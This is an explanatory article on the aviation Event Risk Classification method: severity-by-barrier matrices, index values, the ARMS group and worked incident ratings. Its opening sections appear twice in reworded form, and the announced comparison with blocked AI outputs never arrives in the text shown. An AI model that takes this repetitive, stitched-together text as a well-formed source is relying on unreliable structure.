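# Rating aviation incidents by the barriers that remained, and what the method would say of blocked AI outputs

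## Why do airlines rate an incident by what could have happened?

A large airline records thousands of events a year that hurt nobody, and it rates each one by the accident that might have followed. An event is anything that affected safety or could have, whatever the outcome. Raters judge how bad the accident would have been and how well the remaining barriers would have prevented it. The best-known method is Event Risk Classification (ERC), published in 2010 by the ARMS working group, which was made up mostly of airline safety specialists. Developers of AI systems face a similar question when a filter blocks a harmful output just before it reaches the user.

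Actual outcomes are a poor guide to danger. If two aircraft miss each other by a few metres and land undamaged, a rating based on injury and damage would rank the event among the least serious. Jari Nisula, a safety manager at Airbus who spoke for the ARMS group, gives another example in *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology* (2010). Someone finds a cigarette end in an aircraft lavatory. The cigarette did not start a fire, but it could have, and a fire in flight can destroy an aircraft. Nisula says analysts should always rate against an accident, however improbable, and never against an intermediate state such as a forbidden cigarette or an aircraft that left the hangar with a fault.

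### Safety management systems and their reports

Airlines rate incidents as part of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's standing arrangements for managing safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides an SMS into policy (including who is responsible for safety), risk management, assurance (checking over time that safety measures work) and promotion (training and communication). *Operational Risk Assessment* (Nisula, 2009) puts risk management at the centre, because that is where an airline identifies hazards, assesses them and acts on them.

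From 26 November 2026, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) will extend the requirement for these systems to certificated operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, the maintenance firms that serve them, and certified heliports. ICAO standards do not bind a state where it has notified ICAO of a difference, so practice varies.

A safety department gets its information from several sources. Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff file reports, some required by law and some confidential. Analysts screen recorded flight data for things a crew may not have mentioned, and trained observers sit in on ordinary flights. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) lists all of these as possible inputs to ERC.

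A large airline receives several hundred incident reports a month, from harmless bird strikes to near-collisions, and no department can investigate them all with equal care. Analysts therefore need a quick first rating, both to catch the few events that call for urgent action and to give every event a number, so that they can later look for patterns across the whole database. Nisula is explicit that this is only a first sorting. Analysts then examine some of the events thoroughly.

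### Barriers

A barrier is any equipment, procedure, warning or trained action meant to stop a sequence of events from becoming an accident or to limit the loss. Nisula's list of barriers against a lavatory fire includes the smoking ban, the smoke detector, the fire-resistant waste container, the extinguisher and the non-toxic cabin materials. Some barriers prevent a dangerous state, as when a detection system keeps an aircraft out of windshear (a sudden change in the wind). Others help crews recover from one, as when a collision-avoidance system warns two crews who are already converging. James Reason, a British psychologist, developed the usual model of how barriers work together from around 1990. He saw an organisation's defences as layers, each with weaknesses, and the model became famous as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. Some holes open because a pilot or mechanic makes a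 mistake at that moment. Others have been there for years because of decisions about design, staffing or training. One hole rarely matters, since the next slice usually covers it, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. In this model, an event is a sequence that got through some of the slices, and the obvious question is how many were left and how solid they were.

This picture is simplified. ICAO lists reliance on a linear model of accidents among ERC's limitations, and Nisula notes that barriers interact and that people can bypass them or switch them off.

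### Severity times likelihood

Before ARMS, analysts typically rated an event on a matrix with severity on one axis and probability on the other. Many still do, and ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023) describes the matrix as the most used method of safety risk assessment in aviation and some other fields. The common version is five by five, with severity running from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible) and probability from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable). A rating such as 3B falls into one of three bands: intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. To choose the probability, analysts ask, among other things, whether similar events have happened before.

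That works tolerably well for a hazard with clear limits that will still exist next year. ARMS thought it did not work for a single past event, and Nisula shows why with an invented example. A single-aisle aircraft with 110 passengers lands with its braking reduced by a maintenance error and very nearly runs off the end of the runway. The only damage is a few blown tyres. What rating should the analyst give?

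The analyst could rate the severity of the blown tyres, of the most likely accident (a slow overrun with some injuries and few deaths, if any), or of the worst case, in which everyone on board dies. It is also unclear whether she should allow for a bigger aircraft, more passengers or a more dangerous airport. Likelihood is ambiguous too, since it could mean the likelihood of the same maintenance error, of near-overruns, or of actual overruns, for this aircraft type or for any, here or anywhere.

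These choices can determine the rating. Suppose the airline has had a few near-overruns but has never had an actual overrun or made this maintenance error. Using ICAO's example tables, three analysts could rate the same landing as follows.

| Severity of what? | Likelihood of what? | Rating | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blown tyres (minor) | This maintenance error (not known to have occurred) | 2D | Acceptable |
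| Overrun with serious injuries (hazardous) | Actual overruns (not known to have occurred) | 2B | Tolerable |
| Loss of everyone on board (catastrophic) | Near-overruns (have occurred rarely) | 3A | Intolerable |

The reasoning in the bottom row is bad because it combines the severity of one thing with the frequency of another. An analyst can make this mistake when the matrix's axes are unlabelled.

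ICAO itself warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk, and that some adjust the definitions until the result falls in the green zone, where nobody has to act. It recommends detailed definitions, training, and teams instead of individual raters. One of ARMS's complaints is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2010. ICAO's definition of risk then referred to the "worst foreseeable situation", which for an airliner tends to mean that everyone dies; ICAO now defines severity by the harm that might reasonably occur. An airline could go further and require both axes to refer to the same accident. I think that would fix the mismatch in the table, but the analyst would still have to decide which past events were similar enough to count.

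## Why do airlines rate an incident by what could have happened?

A large airline records thousands of events a year that hurt nobody, and it rates each one by the accident that might have followed. An event is anything that affected safety or could have. Raters judge how bad the accident would have been and how much protection against it remained. The best-known method is Event Risk Classification (ERC), which the ARMS working group, made up mostly of airline safety specialists, published in 2010. Developers of AI systems face a similar question when a filter stops a harmful output just before it reaches the user.

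An incident's outcome is a poor guide to how dangerous it was. If two aircraft miss each other by a few metres and land undamaged, a rating based on injury and damage would rank the event among the least serious. Jari Nisula, a safety manager at Airbus who spoke for the ARMS group, gives the example of a cigarette end found in an aircraft lavatory (Nisula 2010, *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology*). There was no fire, but the cigarette could have started one, and a fire in flight can destroy an aircraft. He says analysts should always rate an incident by the accident it could have led to, however improbable, and never stop at an intermediate state such as a forbidden cigarette or an aircraft that left the hangar with a fault.

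### Safety management systems and their reports

Airlines rate incidents as part of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's standing arrangement for managing safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out the framework, which has four parts: policy, including who is responsible for safety; risk management; assurance, which means checking over time that safety measures work; and promotion, which covers training and communication. Nisula (2009), in *Operational Risk Assessment*, puts risk management at the centre because that is where an airline identifies hazards, assesses them and acts on them.

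From 26 November 2026, under ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), these systems will also be required of certificated operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, the maintenance firms that serve them, and certified heliports. ICAO standards bind a state except where it has notified ICAO that its own practice differs.

Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff send the safety department reports, some required by law and others made in confidence. Analysts screen recorded flight data for things a crew may not have mentioned, and trained observers sit in on ordinary flights. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) lists all of these as possible inputs to ERC.

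A large airline receives several hundred reports a month, ranging from harmless bird strikes to near-collisions, and no department can investigate them all with equal care. Analysts therefore need a quick first rating to catch the few events that require urgent action and to give every event a number, so that they can later look for patterns across the database. Nisula is explicit that this is only a first sorting. Thorough analysis comes later, and only for some events.

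### Barriers

A barrier is any equipment, procedure, warning or trained action meant to stop a sequence of events from becoming an accident or to limit the loss. Nisula's list of barriers against a lavatory fire includes the smoking ban, the smoke detector, the fire-resistant waste container, the extinguisher and the non-toxic cabin materials. Some barriers, such as a detection system that keeps an aircraft out of windshear (a sudden change in the wind), prevent a dangerous state. Others, such as a collision-avoidance system that warns two crews who are already converging, help recover from one. James Reason, a British psychologist, developed the usual picture of how barriers work together from around 1990. He saw an organisation's defences as layers, each with weaknesses, and the picture became famous as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. Some holes open when a pilot or mechanic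 makes a mistake, while others have been there for years because of decisions about design, staffing or training. One hole rarely matters, since the next slice usually covers it, but an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. In this picture, an event is a sequence that got through some of the slices, so the obvious question is how many were left and how solid they were.

This picture is simplified. ICAO lists reliance on a linear model of accidents among ERC's limitations, and Nisula himself notes that barriers interact and that people can bypass them or switch them off.

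### Severity times likelihood

Before ARMS, analysts typically rated an event on a matrix of severity and probability. Many still do. ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023) describes the matrix as the most used method of safety risk assessment in aviation and some other fields. The common version has five rows and five columns, with severity running from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible) and probability from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable). Each rating, such as 3B, counts as intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. To choose the probability, analysts ask, among other things, whether similar occurrences have happened before.

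ARMS had several complaints about this practice, the most basic being about its use on a single past event. Nisula illustrates this with an invented example. A maintenance error has reduced the braking of a single-aisle aircraft carrying 110 passengers. The aircraft lands and very nearly runs off the end of the runway, but the only damage is a few blown tyres. The analyst must then decide how to rate the event.

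The severity and likelihood of an incident are both ambiguous. For severity, the analyst could rate the blown tyres, the likeliest accident (a slow overrun with some injuries and few deaths, if any), or the worst case, in which everyone on board dies. It is also unclear whether she should allow for a bigger aircraft, more passengers or a more dangerous airport. Likelihood could refer to the same maintenance error, near-overruns or actual overruns, for this aircraft type or for any, here or anywhere.

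These choices can determine the rating. Suppose the airline has had a few near-overruns before, but never an actual overrun or this maintenance error. Using ICAO's example tables, three analysts could rate the same landing as follows.

| Severity of what? | Likelihood of what? | Rating | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blown tyres (minor) | This maintenance error (not known to have occurred) | 2D | Acceptable |
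| Overrun with serious injuries (hazardous) | Actual overruns (not known to have occurred) | 2B | Tolerable |
| Loss of everyone on board (catastrophic) | Near-overruns (have occurred rarely) | 3A | Intolerable |

The "intolerable" rating rests on bad reasoning because it combines the severity of one thing with the frequency of another. A matrix labelled only "severity" and "likelihood" allows an analyst to make this mistake.

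ICAO itself warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk, and that some users adjust the definitions until the result lands in the green zone, where no action is required. It recommends detailed definitions, training, and rating by teams instead of individuals. One of ARMS's complaints is also weaker now than in 2010, when ICAO defined risk by reference to the "worst foreseeable situation", which for an airliner tends to mean that everyone on board dies. ICAO now defines severity by the harm that might reasonably occur. An airline could go further and require both axes to refer to the same accident. That would fix the mismatch in the table, but the analyst would still have to decide which past events were similar enough to count.

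### Which risk?

Nisula's way out starts from a definition. He borrows it from Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement in business, for whom risk is a state of uncertainty in which some of the possibilities involve a loss. Nothing about yesterday's landing is uncertain any more. Anyone who proposes to assess its risk therefore has to say which risk, and Nisula finds four candidates:

- the risk of an accident in the event as it happened, which is zero, because there was no accident;
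- the risk that the event would have escalated into an accident that day, given what had already happened;
- the risk that exactly the same event will happen again and end in an accident, which is also zero, because no event repeats itself in every detail;
- the risk that a similar event will happen in the future and end in an accident.

In practice, Nisula argues, analysts had been trying to assess the risk of a similar future event, the vaguest of the four. Managers want to know about future landings, since nobody can change a past one. Using a likelihood axis also leads analysts to do this, because a single event has no frequency. But "similar" has no natural boundary. If the event involved an Airbus A320 at Hong Kong, on a Sunday, in clear weather, with an experienced crew and one thrust reverser out of action, analysts must decide which of those details another event has to share. Nisula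 also gives the example of an Airbus A310 pushing back from the gate in Los Angeles by day. If the aircraft, manoeuvre, airport and time of day could each take just two values, there would already be sixteen different events, each with its own frequency. He says analysts seldom decide consciously which details must match, so two of them can disagree without noticing that they have rated different things.

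Rating each event by its frequency also distorts the total when analysts add the ratings up. Suppose an airline has *n* events of one type, each with severity *S*, and gives each a likelihood score proportional to *n*, say *kn*. Each event is then rated *S* × *kn*, and the *n* ratings add up to *kSn*². A type of event that happens ten times as often will look a hundred times as risky. Real matrices have coarse classes, so the distortion is less exact, but it runs in the same direction. Nisula sums this up as counting frequency twice and severity once. Analysts should also raise the likelihood of all earlier events of a type as it becomes more common. Nisula thinks no airline can keep that up, and ICAO lists the failure to update ratings after new events among the faults that inspectors often cite.

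### Event-based risk

ARMS chose to rate the risk that the event would have escalated into an accident that day. It called this event-based risk, and it leaves aside how often similar events occur. The analyst keeps the aircraft, airport, weather and crew as they were and imagines the event going further. She then judges how bad the most likely accident would have been and how close the event came to it. She judges closeness by the barriers that remained, ignoring any that had already failed.

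Nisula applies this to the near-overrun. The most likely accident would have been a slow overrun with injuries but without multiple deaths. No barrier remained, since only luck or favourable conditions stopped the aircraft on the runway. A net at the end of the runway would have counted as a barrier. The event scores 500 on the ERC matrix, which gives values from 1 to 2500, and requires immediate investigation, although the airline lost only some tyres.

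Nisula asks whether this rating measures risk or only severity, and answers that it includes probability through the remaining safety margin. Analysts account for frequency later, when they add up the values, so it counts only once. In his illustrative chart of unstabilised approaches (those in which the aircraft is not settled on its proper path and speed for landing), one airport has the most events, another has the most per landing, and a third has the highest total risk, perhaps because an overrun there would kill nearly everyone.

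Event-based risk makes clear what is being rated, even when its result is much the same as the older matrix's. ICAO's training course once applied the older matrix to a fuel spill under an A310 that was ready to leave the gate, and rated it 3B, in the middle band. Nisula asks whether that 3B covers only the A310, only that airport, or all fuel spills, and finds no clear answer. His own event-based rating of the spill considers the scarcity of ignition sources, how long the cabin would withstand a fire outside, and the exits available. It also falls in the middle band.

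Event-based risk does not forecast future risk. Nisula points out that tomorrow one would assume all the barriers were back in place, so the risk would be different. To assess future risk, ARMS wrote a companion method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment (SIRA), which deals with a defined safety problem instead of a single event. ERC is also partly subjective, since analysts can differ over whether an event could have escalated and how strong the remaining barriers were. Nisula and ICAO both judge ERC less subjective than the older practice, but neither supports this with a measurement of how often raters agree.

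### The ARMS group

The method began at a workshop in Toulouse in June 2007, and Nisula and Andrew Rose were central to the work that followed. The group's name, ARMS, first stood for Airline Risk Management Solutions and later for Aviation Risk Management Solutions. Most members came from airlines, and others from maintenance organisations and air traffic control. By mid-2009 Nisula estimated their effort at more than 150 working days. He presented the choice of members as a strength, because operational people would produce something their peers could use, even if it would never be fully scientific. Version 4.1 of the group's full report followed in March 2010.

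The ARMS group no longer meets. ICAO noted in 2024 that the method had no custodian, that nobody had reviewed it since 2010, and that its makers had not designed it for any industry other than aviation. Airlines seem to have kept using it. Gallagher's *Is the ARMS methodology for operational risk assessment in aviation organisations still relevant?* (2026), a consultant's article on an insurance broker's website, describes it as still in wide use but gives no figures.

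## How does Event Risk Classification work, step by step?

An analyst who rates an event with ERC answers two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? ARMS offers four answers to each. The severity answer gives the row of a table, the barrier answer gives the column, and the number where they meet is the ERC index.

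| Most credible accident outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row of the original matrix is a single cell because, as Nisula explains, it makes no sense to estimate the safety margin of an event that could not have become an accident. The near-overrun with the blown tyres scored 500 because it belongs at the right-hand end of the major row.

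ARMS considered the concepts behind the two questions universal and the matrix an example of how to apply them. Nisula writes that an organisation may adapt the matrix and its guidance text. ERC is still current, and ICAO's *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) lists it alongside the ordinary risk matrix and several other methods.

### How bad would the accident have been?

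The analyst keeps the circumstances of the day as they were and imagines how the event could have become an accident. According to Nisula, this typically happens when the people involved act differently, the hazard interferes with the flight in a different way, or the barriers behave differently.

One of his examples is a landing in a rainstorm that ended safely. The aircraft could have run off the end of the runway slowly, with many injuries, or at high speed, killing nearly everyone. It could also have left the runway and hit structures, killing several people. In another example, someone finds tools in an aircraft after an uneventful flight. The mechanics' mistake could have caused temporary control problems that injured passengers, or damaged the computers so badly that the crew lost control. It could also have caused computer failures that kept the crew so busy that they flew into the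 ground on approach.

Nisula says improbable scenarios should stay on the list, since the analyst will account for their low probability when answering the barrier question. The analyst then picks the most credible accident from the list, meaning the one most likely to have happened if there had been an accident. When an aircraft lands in a rainstorm, it will most likely stop normally, but that is not an accident, so it is not a candidate. A high-speed overrun is a candidate, but the analyst should choose it only if the circumstances made it the most likely accident.

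The wording of this question varies. Nisula's 2009 slides use "most probable" accident outcome, and the 2010 slides use both "most probable" and "most credible". ICAO asks for the most credible outcome and notes that it differs subtly from the worst outcome, which analysts usually rate on a five-by-five matrix.

ARMS describes the four rows as follows.

- **Catastrophic accident:** the loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths. Typical scenarios are loss of control, a mid-air collision, an uncontrollable fire on board, an explosion, total structural failure and collision with terrain.
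- **Major accident:** one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage to the aircraft. Examples are a high-speed collision on a taxiway and serious injuries from turbulence.
- **Minor injuries or damage:** for example, an accident during pushback, or slight damage from weather. Many of these would not meet ICAO's definition of an accident, but ARMS includes them because somebody still gets hurt or something still breaks.
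- **No accident possible:** the event may have been a nuisance, such as a delay, a diversion or one sick passenger, but it could not have escalated into any of the above.

The top row covers a very wide range of accidents. A collision that would have killed four people in a small aircraft falls in the same row as one that would have killed four hundred, so the index does not reflect the difference. This hardly matters for an airline whose aircraft are all of similar size, but it matters a good deal for an authority that collects reports from everyone, from flying clubs to long-haul airlines.

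Nisula insists that analysts should change the circumstances of an event only in extremely rare cases. He allows one exception, for the loadsheet, the document that gives the crew the aircraft's weight and balance. If somebody typed or read a number wrongly, the analyst may consider a bigger error than the one that occurred. This seems sensible, since a typing error that adds one tonne could as easily have added ten. But the same argument would apply to many other events, such as a vehicle that strayed ten metres onto a runway and could have strayed thirty. If analysts allowed that too, they would soon be rating imaginary variations of events again, which ARMS set out to prevent.

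### How close did it come?

For the barrier question, the analyst considers how many barriers remained and how robust they were. Nisula says barrier systems are too complex for simple rules, so ARMS gives a description and an example for each column instead of a formula.

| Column | What it means | ARMS's example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | A sound safety margin, typically several good barriers | A passenger smokes in the lavatory; the accident would be a fire in flight |
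| Limited | An abnormal situation, harder to manage, but with a considerable margin left | A moderate loading error; the result is slight difficulty raising the nose at take-off |
| Minimal | Some barrier was still in place, but the total effect was very small | A ground-proximity warning sounds just before the aircraft would have hit the ground |
| Not effective | Only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident | The near-overrun |

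The ground-proximity warning system in the "minimal" example may be very reliable, but it earns little credit because the column describes everything that remained, including the crew who had to act on the warning. If they had a few seconds to pull up and no further barrier behind them, the margin was small even though the equipment worked perfectly.

ARMS groups exceptional skill with luck if the airline neither trains nor requires that skill. For example, a pilot might save an aircraft with a technique learned in aerobatic competitions, but another crew would probably not have saved it. Skill that every crew learns counts as a barrier.

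*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021), a set of slides from an ICAO regional officer, also puts accidents that actually happened in the "not effective" column. A crash that kills everyone on board therefore scores 2500, the same as an otherwise identical flight that escaped by chance, because no barrier was left in either case. This may suit an analyst who wants to learn from events, since the lessons from both flights are the same, but it will mislead anyone who reads the index as a measure of harm.

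Nisula's rating of the fuel spill under the A310 uses both questions. He judged that the most credible accident was a fire under the aircraft, with a major outcome. He rated the barriers as limited, noting among other things that a fire that started later would have missed the aircraft, because the aircraft would no longer have been standing on the fuel. Together, the two ratings give a score of 21.

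An analyst who thought the barriers effective would have scored the spill 10 instead of 21, and one who thought them minimal would have scored it 101. One who agreed with Nisula about the barriers but expected the fire to kill three or more people would have scored it 102. These are modest disagreements, each a move of one cell, but two of them multiply the rating by about five.

### What happens after the rating

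Each cell also has a colour, which determines what the airline does next. The airline investigates a red event immediately and takes action. A yellow event needs an investigation or a further risk assessment. A green event goes into the database, which the airline uses for continuous improvement, mainly by searching for trends. Chakib adds that an airline can treat a single red event as a safety issue, ARMS's term for a defined problem in the operation, such as windshear on the approach to a particular airport. Ordinarily, an airline identifies a safety issue from several similar events.

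In ARMS's examples, events rated 500, 502 and 2500 are red, those rated 20, 21 and 50 are yellow, and an event rated 1 is green. ICAO notes that users may adapt the bands, so what an airline must do about an event rated 100 depends on the matrix it uses.

ARMS wants analysts to make this rating within a day or two, usually long before anyone knows why the event happened. Nisula says they should be able to do it from the two questions alone, without the guidance text, and that having only four classes for each question makes it easier. ICAO is a little more demanding. It wants competent people to make the rating with, or supported by, staff who know the operation. It generally recommends training, although it thinks someone could understand the method reasonably well by reading the ARMS manual.

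Some events need almost no human input to classify. Nisula suggests ready-made flowcharts for simple, repetitive ones, such as harmless bird strikes. He also shows a map, based on ERC values, of where risk had accumulated in the airspace around London. Analysts gathered controllers' reports, conflict warnings, separation alerts and encounters with wake vortices (the rough air behind an aircraft), and gave each event its value semi-automatically.

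A quick rating will sometimes be wrong. If an analyst rates an event too high, the airline carries out an unnecessary investigation, which will probably reveal the mistake. If she rates it too low, the event goes into the database, and perhaps nobody looks at it again until a trend turns up. That is a reason to choose the higher cell when in doubt, at least for the colour. But this habit would inflate the airline's statistics, because they also use the index.

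The analyst never has to revise a rating because of later, similar events, but she may have to if the facts of the original event turn out to be different, for instance if an investigator finds that a warning she had counted on was not working that day.

### Four cases from ARMS

The ARMS report works through four events, and they are a better guide to the method than the definitions are.

One example is a collision-avoidance alert among light aircraft. The imagined accident is a mid-air collision, which ARMS lists as catastrophic, so the row is easy to choose. The alert was a barrier that worked, but a collision-avoidance system is meant for when the measures that keep aircraft apart have already failed. ARMS rated the event 502, in the "minimal" column. Nisula treats the ground-proximity warning the same way.

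Another example involves a microlight, a very small, light aircraft, which the crew saw only by luck. The feared accident is again catastrophic, but no barrier remained to prevent it, so ARMS rated the event 2500. That is the highest value in the matrix and five times the rating of the event in which an alert worked.

Someone could dispute the microlight rating. Pilots are trained to look out of the window, so a crew that sees another aircraft has arguably used a barrier, which would put the event in the "minimal" column with a rating of 502. ARMS evidently thought this sighting was chance. To settle the question, a rater would need details such as whether anyone was looking and how long the microlight was visible. Both values are red, so the choice would change the statistics but not the airline's immediate response.

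The third case, a kite on approach, shows what to do when an event could have led to more than one accident. ARMS rated two possible accidents. One had a minor outcome and minimal remaining barriers, which gives 20, and the other had a catastrophic outcome and effective remaining barriers, which gives 50. The analyst keeps the higher rating, so the event scores 50. The barriers differ because the barrier question always concerns what lies between the event and a particular accident. There may be almost nothing to stop a kite from scratching an aircraft but a great deal to stop it from bringing one down.

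The rule of keeping the higher rating conflicts slightly with the instruction to pick the most credible accident. If a kite does any harm, the most credible result is minor damage, so an analyst who took the instruction literally would stop at 20. The rule corrects for that, which matters little for the kite, since 20 and 50 are both yellow, but in other cases the milder accident could hide a much worse one.

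If an event could have led to several accidents, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on and losses *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, its total risk is the sum *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … ERC keeps only the largest term, which saves the analyst from listing every conceivable accident. With two accidents, the largest term is at least half of the sum, so she understates the total by at most a factor of two. For the kite, she reports 50 instead of 70. This error is small compared with the factors of five elsewhere in the matrix.

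The rule has a drawback at the low end of the scale. The smallest number in the catastrophic row is 50, which is yellow, so under these bands an event can never be green if the analyst accepts a catastrophic accident as credible, no matter how many good barriers remained. Nisula lists three accidents that the cigarette end in the lavatory could have caused: a fire that injures a few passengers, toxic fumes that kill some of them, and a fire that makes the aircraft uncontrollable. Because the barriers were effective, the last of these gives 50, and the airline must still look into the event further.

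An imaginative analyst could do this with almost any event. ARMS's only safeguard is that she may disregard an accident that was virtually impossible. She has to use her own judgement to tell "virtually impossible" from merely "improbable", and if she rules out few accidents, much of the database will turn yellow and the colours will no longer help to sort events. An airline can deal with this by giving common events a fixed rating, as Nisula proposes for bird strikes, or by moving the bands.

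The last of the four events is a missing cockpit door, which ARMS rated 1, meaning it could not have become an accident. This may surprise some readers, since a modern cockpit door is meant to keep attackers out. The rating is defensible on ARMS's own terms, because the analyst keeps the circumstances as they were, and if nobody on that flight was trying to get into the cockpit, there was nothing to escalate. But Nisula counts the actions of the people involved among the ways an event can escalate, and a passenger could have decided to walk in. Much also depends on whether an organisation regards an attack as an accident. According to Chakib, the European scheme for rating occurrences includes security among its types of accident, so an analyst using it would at least have to consider the possibility of an attack.

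### Where the numbers come from

Nisula says that ARMS derived the index values "semi-scientifically". The group found in insurance data that the losses from minor, major and catastrophic accidents were in a ratio of roughly 1:5:25. The values therefore rise by a factor of five from row to row, from 2 to 10 to 50 in the left-hand column and from 100 to 500 to 2500 in the right-hand column. The group also wanted both scales to be roughly exponential and the highest value to be at least about a thousand times the lowest.

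The horizontal scale has a weaker basis. The ARMS report copied the ratio of five from the vertical scale for symmetry, so the steps between columns are not based on measurements of how often barriers fail. The ratio also doesn't hold for every step. The index rises fivefold from limited to minimal and from minimal to not effective, but only doubles from effective to limited.

Each index in the matrix is the product of a row weight and a column weight, give or take two points. The row weights are 2, 10 and 50, and the column weights are 1, 2, 10 and 50. For a major accident with limited barriers, for example, the product is 10 × 2 = 20, and the matrix has 21. The other indexes that differ from their products are 101, 102 and 502. Small diagrams elsewhere in Nisula's slides show 20, 100, 100 and 500 in those four cells. He does not say why ARMS changed them, but the change makes all thirteen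 values different, so a number in the database identifies its cell. For example, 100 is a minor accident that only luck prevented, and 102 is a catastrophic one with limited barriers still in place.

The index is best read as a relative weight, because the column weights cannot stand for probabilities. If they did, an accident would be fifty times as likely when only luck remains as when the barriers are effective. Suppose that half of all events stopped by luck alone would end in an accident if they were repeated. Then one in a hundred events with effective barriers would too, and about one in every hundred cigarettes smoked in a lavatory would destroy an aircraft. The actual rate is far lower, so the real difference between the two ends of the scale must be far greater than fiftyfold.

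The companion method, SIRA, has a much longer scale. The analyst estimates how often a set of barriers will fail, choosing from classes that run in factors of ten from practically always to once in ten million times. Nisula argues that this spacing makes the judgement easier, because people seldom hesitate between classes that are so far apart. ERC has only verbal classes, and "effective" and "limited" are much closer together.

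The small step between effective and limited still has an advantage. The distinction is a fine one to draw within a day or two of an event, and an analyst who gets it wrong changes the index only by a factor of two. A mistake between limited and minimal changes it by a factor of five. The drawback is that the best-protected events weigh more than they should. If the analyst rates the cigarette end 50 and the near-overrun 500, ten cigarette ends count for as much as an aircraft that stopped on the runway by luck. I doubt that many safety managers would agree with that, and airlines receive a great many reports of events like the cigarette end.

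The vertical scale is open to a similar objection. SIRA takes its limits from the certification rules for large aircraft, which allow a probability of at most one in a billion for a catastrophic accident, one in ten million for a major one, and one in a hundred thousand for a minor one. By that standard a catastrophic accident is ten thousand times as bad as a minor one, but the ERC matrix makes it only twenty-five times as bad. As a result, a pushback accident avoided by pure luck (100) scores about the same as a loss of control where limited barriers remained (102), and higher than a loss of control where effective barriers remained (50). The ratio is probably so low because insurance losses measure money.

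ARMS could have chosen other values. A simplified matrix in Nisula's slides has values that rise by a factor of about three at every step in both directions, up to a maximum of 1000. He does not say whether it was an earlier draft or only an illustration. Applying it to the same events shows how much the results depend on the values chosen.

| Event | ERC matrix | Matrix with steps of about three |
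|---|---|---|
| Microlight seen by luck | 2500 | 1000 |
| Collision-avoidance alert | 502 | 300 |
| Near-overrun | 500 | 300 |
| Kite on approach | 50 | 30 |
| Fuel spill | 21 | 30 |
| Missing cockpit door | 1 | 1 |

The order of the events is almost the same on both matrices, so the choice between them matters little to an analyst who only wants to know what to look at first. The ratios between the scores differ a lot, however. One near-overrun is worth about 24 fuel spills on the ERC matrix and 10 on the other. The kite scores more than twice as much as the fuel spill on the ERC matrix, but the two score the same on the other. These differences don't affect the colour an event receives, but they would affect any chart that adds up the values.

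Nisula suggests checking the matrix's values by asking how many of your least serious events you would consider equal in combined risk to one of your most serious, a fatal accident avoided by pure luck. The ERC matrix implies 2500. Nisula explicitly says that a manager who finds that figure absurd can change the values, but two airlines with different values can no longer compare their totals. This works against another ARMS goal, given in its mission statement, of common methods that would let organisations share more and learn from one another.

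## How do analysts judge the barriers that remained?

The second ERC question is harder than the first because the analyst has to decide what counts as a barrier and how far to trust it. Under the ARMS rule, she ignores barriers that had already failed and counts the one that ended the sequence, called the stopping barrier, and any others still in place behind it.

### Which barriers count

An example in Nisula's slides shows how the rule works. A mechanic cross-connects an aircraft's flight controls, so the aircraft responds the wrong way when the pilot moves them. The maintenance team should test the controls after the job, and the pilots should test them again while taxiing to the runway. If both tests miss the error, the crew will probably lose control just after takeoff.

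Suppose this happens to three aircraft. The error causes no harm in any of them, but the danger ends at a different point each time. Nisula does not rate these events, so the last column applies his definitions to them.

| How the event ended | Failed barriers | Stopping barrier | Others still in place | Plausible ERC index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanics found the error in their test | None | Mechanics' test | Pilots' test | 50 or 102 |
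| The pilots found it while taxiing | Mechanics' test | Pilots' test | Hardly any | 502 |
| The aircraft flew safely, because the error affected only one pilot's controls and the other pilot happened to be flying | Both tests | None | None | 2500 |

Analysts give no credit for a test that missed the error, because it could no longer help that day, but they don't add a penalty either. An error that got past five barriers scores the same as one that got past one, as long as the same protection remained.

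The barrier that stopped the accident sequence counts as one that remained, although the ARMS report seems to contradict this when it warns analysts not to rate "what stopped the accident sequence" instead of "what was left". ARMS's own ratings include the stopping barrier. The event with the collision-avoidance alert scored 502, and the one in which the crew saw a microlight by luck scored 2500. The main difference between them was the alert that stopped the first sequence. If analysts left the stopping barrier out, the pilots who found the error while taxiing would have had almost nothing left, and their event would score about the same as the flight saved by luck.

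The warning makes more sense as advice not to stop counting too early. In each of the first two rows of the table, one test stopped the error, and Nisula estimates that the two tests are equally reliable. An analyst who rated only the test that stopped the error would therefore put both events in the same column. If she asks what was left, she also counts the pilots' test for the aircraft in the hangar, because that test was still to come. "Left" has to mean left just before the stopping barrier acted.

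The same reading helps when luck ends a sequence early. Suppose a passing engineer happens to notice the controls moving the wrong way before anyone has tested them. Both tests were still to come, so the event does not belong in the "not effective" column. The analyst must still check that the barriers she counts would have worked, since an empty fire extinguisher is a failed barrier even if nobody has tried to use it.

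### Number and robustness

The number of remaining barriers can mislead unless the analyst also weighs how robust they are. Three checks that each miss one error in 10 will together let through one in 1,000 if they fail independently, and more if they tend to miss the same errors. A single device that fails once in 10,000 times lets through a tenth as many errors as three independent checks.

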